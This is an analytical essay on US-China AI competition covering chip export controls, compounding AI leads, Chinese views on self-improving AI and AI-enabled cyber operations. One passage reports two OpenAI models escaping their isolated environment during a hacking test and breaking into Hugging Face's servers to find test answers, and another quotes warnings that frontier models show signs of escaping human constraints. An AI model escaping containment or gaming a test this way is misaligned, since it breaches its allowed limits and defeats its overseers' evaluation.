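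Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the compounding argument explicit in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought DeepSeek's low costs fitted the usual trend and did not show that the controls had failed. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones to have such AI. Amodei was unsure how long this would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI could help build even better AI. He also supported the controls because he thought China might put more of its talent and money into military uses if the two countries had equally good models.

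In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. Its stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

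### Selling China the second-best chips

Later decisions loosened the controls. The administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, but it allowed them in July and approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in December. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for the H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. According to the Bureau's announcement, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

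This was a commercial argument. The licence conditions dealt with volume and military use. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists a cap on exports at half the processing power shipped to American customers, a ban on restricted military users and checks on remote access. Civilian laboratories could still apply to buy H200s to speed up their AI research, the use that someone worried about a compounding lead would most want to prevent.

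Sullivan, by then out of office, called the decision "nuts". In January 2026 he and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the right policy depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or heading for a plateau. They thought that if it is accelerating, China could not imitate it quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain. Sullivan's case for a large lead now included a version of the fourth premise, that spillover is too slow to keep up.

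In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire estimated that the sales could add the equivalent of two to three years' growth to China's domestic AI compute in 2026 alone. But by April no H200s had reached China, according to David Feith's Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Beijing had approved some purchases but limited them to protect its push for self-reliance. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials wanted to make laboratories use Huawei's chips, while others were holding out for better American ones or already getting them by other routes.

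### Closing the route through foreign data centres

One way around the controls was to rent chips abroad. American law restricted the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese laboratory could train models in a Malaysian data centre. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369–22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its *2028* paper in May.

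Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may also have bought advanced chips outright. Feith says the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule apparently allowed this for months, because the rule had absorbed earlier restrictions on such sales. But the Commerce Department said on May 31 that a licence requirement dating from 2023 had remained in force throughout (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

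The rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which measures chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. With 760 similar chips, the final training of DeepSeek V3 would have taken about five months, so the threshold allows modest projects but not the largest models of 2026. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

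In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing controls, and cites national security. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title is not evidence that it believes an AI lead compounds.

### The case for tighter controls in 2026

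Anthropic's paper contains the most direct statement of the compounding argument. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the loop tightens as AI does more of the research. In this way, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic has other reasons for wanting an American lead as well. It fears that China's government would use better AI for repression and cyberattacks, and that the country with the best models would shape international rules. These would be reasons to want a lead even if it never grew. (Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition.)

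Estimates of chip production support the claim that China has a severe shortage:

| Source | Huawei's expected AI chip output in 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citing an analysis of company roadmaps | 4% | Nvidia |
| Feith, citing the Institute for Progress | about 1–2% | All American production |

In the second estimate, American companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, while Huawei produces the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The percentages differ partly because Google and Amazon also design AI chips. On Anthropic's figures, Huawei's share falls to 2% in 2027. Both estimates are forecasts from sources that favour strict controls, but Huawei would remain far behind even if it made three times as much as expected.

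China is less far behind in available compute than in chip production. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American advantage at 50–100 times in chip production but only about ten times in available compute. They attribute the difference to four gaps in the export controls: licensed sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud access. The November rule restricts cloud access and tightens checks on foreign factories, but H200 sales remain possible.

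### Could the lead grow to 18 months?

In the Financial Times column *China’s own Mythos is coming*, written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, McGuire says the American lead could grow from seven months to "18 or more". He assumes that the United States stops all exports of AI chips to China, curbs smuggling and blocks Chinese access to cloud computing and American models. He also assumes an end to exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, including foreign machines that use American technology.

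McGuire gives no calculation, but Fist and colleagues provide figures that allow a rough check:

| Part of the lead | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Present lead, with ten times China's compute | 8 months |
| Stopping distillation | about 7 months |
| Raising the compute advantage to well over 100 times | several months |
| Best case for all policies together | over 24 months |

The first two add up to 15 months, so stronger chip controls would have to add only three more to reach 18, but nine to reach 24. Nine is not absurd. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth eight months, another tenfold increase might add eight more, for a total of 23.

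However, nearly half of that gain comes from stopping distillation, which is not a chip control. The seven-month figure is also an estimate by the American AI industry, which wants the government to act. Without that gain, the same rule gives a lead of 16 months at a hundredfold advantage. That advantage would also take time to reach, because China would keep the chips it already has. If American compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of catch-up time, the advantage would take 20 months to grow tenfold even if China added no chips.

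The calendar lag can grow by at most one month each month, so going from seven months to 18 would take at least 11 months, even if Chinese progress stopped completely. It would take 22 months if Chinese laboratories advanced at half the American pace.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. With a one-year interval and the same improvement per release, Moonshot would progress half as fast. A seven-month lag in November 2026 would then reach 18 months in about September 2028. The lag would grow more slowly if the longer interval led to larger improvements per release, which it could. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat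 as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months.

In the week the new rule was announced, it led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At the late-October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, that sum would have rented about 2,200 chips for a year. Data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. If they succeed, the rule will give the leader more compute and the follower less.

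Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three to four times as large. If that is true, the chip shortage is slowing Z.AI down but also pushing it to find efficiency gains that make chips matter less.

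An 18-month lag would not show that the lead compounds. If China's compute were a hundredth of America's but grew at the same rate, its models could stay 18 months behind indefinitely. The lag would keep growing only if the chip shortage stopped Chinese research from accelerating as American research does. That is plausible if progress depends on large experiments, because automated researchers couldn't make up for the missing chips. If automated researchers could compensate for the shortage, the controls would delay China's acceleration without preventing it.

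### A lead as time for safety

McGuire wants a longer lead mainly to protect American computer systems. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human researcher, and he expected China to have a similar model in about seven months. Until then, American companies could use their own models to find and fix the flaws. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles every five months. At that rate, the leader's model would be about 2.6 times as capable at hacking as its rival's with a seven-month lead, and about 12 times as capable with an 18-month lead. A longer lead would help defenders even if it did not compound, but they would have to keep looking for flaws, since each new model can find some that the last one missed.

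A lead could also let the leader slow down. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel more pressure to release models without adequate precautions, and that governments hesitate to regulate them. Fist and colleagues think that with a larger lead, American companies could move compute from automated research to safety and security work.

A lead over China does not slow competition between American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be 18 months ahead of Moonshot and still be within weeks of one another. To use that lead for safety, they would have to agree to slow down, or a government would have to make them all do so.

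Many of their employees have asked the government to prepare for this. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

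Fist and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the letter. They found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but thought the claims that this is dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments. They propose thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to useful applications of existing models. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

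An international effort would need China, and tighter controls may not help persuade it to join. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Gan's model partly supports this, since a follower that is further behind needs longer to catch up by cheating. But China would have less reason to sign an agreement that froze a large American lead than one that, like Plan A, guaranteed a tie.

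### The case against

The Brookings commentary accepts that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were close, but argues that it probably isn't. Much of its evidence for this is now out of date. The commentary, published on February 26, 2026, said that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and that the leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. American progress on Epoch AI's index then sped up, and METR's finding about Anthropic's acceleration is also evidence against a plateau.

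Brookings also noted that Zhipu had built GLM-5 entirely with Chinese chips. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that foreign compute still matters to the company. The argument about commercial cost still holds whatever happens to AI, because export controls shut American suppliers out of the largest chip market and leave it to their Chinese competitors. Faster progress also doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, so someone who still expects a plateau could reasonably prefer looser controls.

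Another objection is that the controls help China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the latest restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more incentive to develop its own. Feith replies that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable restrictions. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases fit both views. They show that Beijing would protect Huawei's market even if the United States sold chips freely, but also that it sees foreign chips as a threat to domestic ones, which American controls remove. The effect also depends on whether China can buy the machines to make chips. In 2024 it bought more deep ultraviolet lithography machines, a key type, from the Dutch company ASML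 than all other countries combined.

Smuggling makes the controls less effective. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI compute. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. Without the smuggled chips, China's compute disadvantage would grow from tenfold to fifteenfold. By the rule that each tenfold advantage is worth eight months, even perfect enforcement would add less than a month and a half to the American lead.

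The controls could also provoke the race they are meant to help the United States win. If Chinese leaders believe the United States is about to gain a lead they can never close, they have a strong reason to steal model weights, neglect safety or retaliate while they still can. The threat of retaliation has already affected American policy. According to Feith, the Trump administration shelved a rule in 2025 that would have extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, after Beijing threatened to respond. Jessica Brandt, another contributor to McGuire and colleagues' collection, thinks "race" is the wrong metaphor because the two countries compete continuously in several areas and there is no single moment of victory. But if a lead does compound, a follower can run out of time to catch up. Tighter controls would then put more pressure on China to take risks while easing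 some of the pressure on American companies.

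## Chinese official and researcher views on self-improving AI

Chinese leaders would have reason to take such risks if they believed the American lead was about to become permanent, but their public statements give little sign that they do. Official texts mostly present AI as a tool for the economy and, more recently, as a possible danger to humanity. Chinese laboratories talk much more about self-improving AI than officials do, and some commentators now fear that it will leave China behind.

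### What the state wants from AI

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus programme. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April that it aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. In his view, Chinese policymakers want AI to make many industries more productive and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

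Party journals describe AI in similar terms. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) quotes the new five-year plan, which calls for China to use its plentiful data, complete industrial system and wide range of applications to deepen and expand AI Plus. Yang writes that AI is a production tool, not a "digital life" or a separate mind. Yang thinks people who miss this may panic about machines replacing humans or expect algorithms to solve everything, and that either mistake could lead to bad strategy.

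Yang also argues that AI gains compound, but through the use of AI rather than through AI doing research. In Yang's account, China's millions of manufacturing companies give AI developers a constant supply of real problems, and solving them makes the systems better and more widely useful. This is the learning from deployment in RAND's model, and it requires chips. Yang admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Yang also thinks China has relied too long on "following" innovation and must now lead.

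Other official texts are just as ambitious. Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖, 2026), who heads a government research academy, cites President Xi Jinping's instruction that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that China is in the first tier of AI development and at a critical window. These texts suggest that China is not content to stay second. But the ambition covers chips, factories and services as well as the best models, and a country can pursue it without expecting any one model to decide the outcome.

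In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi said that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. A commentator on *Qiushi*'s website (2026) explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. In the *People's Daily*, Meng Fanzhe (孟繁哲, 2026) wrote that AI development should be judged by how many real problems it solves and for how many people, as well as by how much compute a country has or how large its models are.

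### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

Chinese official media had already covered extreme risks from AI. In February, a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about why safety should come first in work on superintelligence, and China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026). The subject became more concrete in July, when two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to look for material about the test.

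In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compared the models to a pupil who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, no longer science fiction. But Zhong firmly rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach. Meng used the same incident to argue for open models. Several closed models had refused to analyse the attack because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face's engineers ran a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

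On November 16, *Qiushi* went further with *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), according to the article, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and risks to human survival might even appear. It also says that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, which makes their abilities hard to predict with existing tests.

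These sentences are a small part of a long article. The warning about survival comes last in a paragraph on cross-border dangers, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such dangers alone, and criticises "individual countries" for repeated export controls that split the AI supply chain and damage trust. The article does not call for slower development.

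Qing Yuan also does not discuss which country would have an intelligence explosion first. The article treats an explosion as a danger to everyone, while the compounding argument treats it as a benefit to the leader. Qing Yuan does worry about inequality between rich and developing countries, and cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture investment in the industry.

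Analysts disagree about how much the warning means. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The key term, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous, since some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. The article is good evidence that the idea is now acceptable at a high level of the Party, but weak evidence that Xi shares it. The article has not changed the AI Plus programme.

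### What each government said about the November talks

Three days after the article came out, Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They had already discussed AI in Washington in September, when the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue with its next session in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the September discussion of AI "in-depth" and said countries should seek consensus as the technology develops (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence*).

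Trump sounded less cooperative at the time. He said the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way, and he rejected combining the two countries' AI efforts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs notes, so outsiders know about the agreement mostly from the American side.

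Trump's statements in September and November are compatible, because two rivals can agree on safety rules without sharing technology. Keeping people involved in military decisions would not slow AI research in either country. China's willingness to talk is hard to interpret, because a government would want an agreement that restrained the leading country whether it feared falling permanently behind or mainly feared losing control of AI.

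### Laboratory leaders

Leaders of Chinese AI companies are much more direct about self-improvement. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, considers it a critical route to AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports his argument that AI systems able to improve their own development could transform research but would make human oversight harder. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

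Luo Fuli leads development of the MiMo models at Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. In March she told the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that a practical way to achieve it already existed. Chow notes that major policymakers and investors were in the audience, so Chinese officials have heard these ideas directly from the industry.

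Such statements show what companies want to achieve, and they are also good advertising. TMTPost's *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* ("Have the Chinese built the 'lithography machine' for making AI?") describes how the term spread through Chinese product launches in September and October. At its annual cloud conference, Alibaba presented work on training models, running them, and designing them together with chips. Z.ai had an AI agent design and improve the system that runs its models, and DeepSeek and MiniMax also adopted the term. According to the article, there is no public standard for what counts, so companies apply the same name to very different work.

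Some Chinese AI leaders are pessimistic because American companies have far more compute. At the panel Geopolitechs reported on, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years at about 20%, and called even that optimistic. He thought American companies were putting much of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies needed most of theirs to serve customers. If he is right, China's disadvantage in research compute is larger than the difference in total compute suggests, and a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would depend on research compute.

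Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Kyle Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's spending was about $80 billion in 2025 alone, or four to five times as much per year. Moonshot reportedly fears losing foreign data centres, which also suggests limited resources. These companies want AI to speed up their research, but they do not sound confident that this would put them ahead.

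### Five levels of autonomy

Chinese researchers are also trying to define their goal. In September 2026, a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a survey of 491 studies. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), the survey sets out a five-stage path to AI that improves without human intervention. Its subtitle, *Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, implies that existing systems have not achieved this.

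The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and online research, used a different five-level scale to rate how much of their own work AI could do:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with single steps | Direct and carry out the work |
| 2 | Follows set procedures | Write the procedures and handle exceptions |
| 3 | Manages and adapts routine work | Approve important decisions |
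| 4 | Plans, carries out and repeats work | Set the goals and limits |
| 5 | Also chooses research goals and coordinates improvement at every stage | Give no routine direction |

Nine of the main contributors each rated 11 kinds of task. The tasks ended up between levels 2 and 4, meaning AI did more than help with single steps but did not choose what to research. METR likewise found that Anthropic's research still needed people. However, the ratings are the contributors' opinions about their own project, and the scale measures autonomy, not how much faster the work went.

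Much of this research is public, and some of it is joint work between Chinese and American institutions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies recursive self-improvement to robots. Its authors come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaomi, as well as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Stanford. General ideas about how to automate research are therefore unlikely to stay in one country, though the details that make them work inside a leading laboratory might.

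### ForgeKernel and ForgeTrain

The Chinese project with the clearest numbers is ForgeKernel, from ModelBest (面壁智能), a company of about a hundred people. It is an AI agent that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A model uses the same kernels constantly, so a faster kernel saves compute in both training and use. Writing a good one requires detailed knowledge of the chip, and ModelBest says human experts often take months to redesign a complex kernel.

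On October 30, ModelBest began a livestream in which ForgeKernel tried to beat FlashMLA, a kernel that DeepSeek's engineers had written for the attention step in language models. The agent had one Nvidia B200 chip, a mathematical definition of the operation and the limits of the hardware. It had no access to DeepSeek's code. TMTPost gives the results:

| Stage | Running time, in microseconds |
|---|---|
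| First correct version | 1,834 |
| Within four hours | 593 |
| Final version, after 22.5 hours | 472 |
| DeepSeek's FlashMLA | 518 |

The agent went through 42 rounds of changes, and people wrote none of the code. Late in the run, it found two data streams competing for access to memory and delayed one, which saved another 2.4%.

The final kernel takes about 9% less time than DeepSeek's. If a model spent 30% of its running time on this operation, the whole model would run less than 3% faster. Li Yuxuan, who leads this work at ModelBest, suggests judging any such project by which parts of research it affects, what share of the total they make up and how much it improves them. By that standard, ForgeKernel shows that AI can do a difficult, highly specialised job well, but it doesn't show that research as a whole has sped up.

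Another ModelBest system, ForgeTrain, covers more of the process. Starting from an empty folder, AI took about two days to write a training framework that outperformed one human engineers had refined for years. ModelBest has trained its MiniCPM models this way since May. This is an early form of the feedback loop, since AI builds the tools that train the next AI. But ModelBest specialises in small models, and it tested ForgeKernel's kernels in a long training run of MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about one billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. TMTPost's article is an admiring piece by an outside contributor, so its broader claims deserve more caution than the measured times.

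ForgeKernel may matter most for Chinese chips. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from nearly 20 years of carefully written kernels, and engineers have to adapt this kind of software to every new Huawei chip. In October, ForgeKernel came first in Huawei's rankings for three of its chips, with a score 37.1% above the runner-up on the newest one. To switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, ModelBest had to replace only the tool that measures performance. Automation could therefore help a follower limited by export controls get more work out of its domestic chips. Gains of this size cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though, and ModelBest has released ForgeKernel openly, so American companies can use it too.

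### Commentators who fear the end of fast following

Qi Ruifeng's December 2026 article gives the clearest Chinese version of the compounding argument. As an AI entrepreneur, Qi finds it hard to imagine a company leaving all its research to people once a rival has used AI to double its own productivity. Qi expects AI research to eventually become a fully automated loop unless companies or governments hold it back. Limited compute and diminishing returns would affect how fast and how far this goes, but probably not the direction.

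Qi worries that several things that helped China catch up are weakening at once. Training AI agents takes more and more compute because the models have to attempt long tasks repeatedly, so efficient design in the first stage of training saves a smaller share of the total. American companies are blocking distillation and also making their models cheaper to use, which threatens the price advantage that made slightly weaker Chinese models attractive.

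But Qi's pessimism is mainly about language models. ByteDance is among the world leaders in video generation, and China's factories could provide robotics data that the United States lacks. Qi also sees no basis for concluding that the United States will lead permanently, and suggests watching research speed over the next two or three years.

Less than three months earlier, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) had concluded in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance") that the gap at the frontier was still narrowing. Zhou relied on summer results such as Kimi K3's fourth place in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Qi wrote after Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and METR had published its estimate for Anthropic, and this new evidence probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhou also thought that electricity was replacing chips as the main limit on AI. That would favour China,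 which has the world's largest power industry, but the claim is hard to reconcile with what Chinese laboratories say about their own shortage of chips.

Other Chinese writers doubt that the United States is pursuing the right goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng sees China's AI industry as more resilient than America's, which has made an expensive bet on superintelligence. According to a summary in ChinaTechNews, the scholar Jiang Yuhao notes that huge spending on AI has hardly raised productivity outside the technology sector, especially in America. If they are right, even a large lead in models could be worth little. They dispute the fifth premise, that the gap matters, but their objection is not evidence that Chinese laboratories can keep up.

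### Is China racing?

Kyle Chan thinks China is competing on efficient models, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines rather than racing to AGI. He acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI but considers them exceptions to the general direction of policy and industry. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, has a similar impression. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he describes Chinese AI developers as more interested in useful applications than in AGI timelines or self-improvement.

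The alternative is that the state pursues adoption while China's leading laboratories race. This fitted the evidence better by November 2026, because Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi had joined DeepSeek and Alibaba in talking about AGI or self-improvement. The state has also shown interest in general AI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes work at about 30 organisations under the 2017 national AI plan, including research on brain-inspired AI, and concludes that China saw this work as moving towards general AI.

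However, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Someone who expects progress to slow near human level has little reason to fear a growing lead, because the follower would soon reach the same level.

If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares most about adoption, it can accept models six months behind the best, as long as they are good enough for China's factories and hospitals. It has much less reason to accept a gap that keeps widening, since better American models could eventually beat Chinese ones in those uses too. Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so they could change if the shortage eased. Beijing clearly does not accept the American lead in chips. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, an effort Chan compares to the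 Manhattan Project.

If Chinese laboratories are already racing, they will automate their research whether or not the state asks them to, so Beijing's acceptance matters less at first. That makes China more likely to accelerate late than never to accelerate. The state's choice would become important once the laboratories needed something only it could provide, such as a large share of the country's chips. The scenario in *AI 2027* includes this kind of centralisation, but China's actual compute is still spread across competing companies.

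Some signs suggest that Beijing has begun to treat its best models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to them. But Beijing also restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200, although its laboratories were short of compute. A government that expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within a year or two would probably have bought every chip it could. The restriction makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which it has time to build its own chips. It would not have that time if an AI lead compounded quickly.

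## Whether a capability gap becomes lasting national power

Beijing can afford to be patient, even if American models keep pulling ahead, as long as the United States cannot turn better models into power before Chinese laboratories catch up. How long that takes depends on the route:

| Route | What has to happen once the model exists | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Adapt the model, find software flaws, break into networks | Weeks to months |
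| Weapons research | Design, test and mass-produce weapons, then train forces to use them | Years |
| Economic growth | Reorganise businesses, build data centres, power stations and factories | Years to decades |

Recent evidence supports only the first estimate, while the other two rest mainly on experience with older technologies. In RAND's model, even leads driven by an intelligence explosion typically took about ten years to produce a 100-fold income gap. With a lag of six months, cyber operations are the only route clearly fast enough at today's pace.

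Weapons research also has the hardest goal, because dominating a nuclear power means preventing it from retaliating. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them. Either way, the leader would have to build a lot of hardware, and its rival might notice before it was ready.

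### What Mythos could do, and for how long

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Ho (2026) estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that it was about seven months ahead of the trend on combined hacking benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished the task, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Real targets are harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders.

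The United States could use such a model to protect its own networks, to spy or to sabotage. Defenders got Mythos first, through Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing. Companies in the programme found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the National Security Agency (NSA) first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were helping the agency, and that China and Iran were possible targets. Neither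 Anthropic nor the NSA has confirmed this. If the report is right, offensive work began about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Defence and attack conflict, because once a developer repairs a flaw in widely used software, the NSA can no longer exploit it, and Chinese users get the repair too. But an intruder who breaks in before the repair can leave hidden access behind. A few months' lead in hacking might therefore provide years of intelligence, or a way to disrupt the rival's AI research.

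Whether a country can use its lead to intimidate a rival is more doubtful. General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's cyber forces, confirmed in November that Britain conducts offensive operations, and said hostile states must understand that their own attacks will have consequences. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, says in *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (Matthews, 2026) that such intimidation has long been known not to work. The same article describes an attack on hundreds of French supermarkets that started fires and destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros. French authorities blamed Iran, one of the countries Britain was trying to deter.

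The American monopoly on Mythos-like abilities was short, and Anthropic lost its own within a month:

| Model | Released or announced, 2026 | Result in the simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | April | finished 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | June | reached step 11 of 32 on average |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July | finished 1 of 10, reached step 17 on average |

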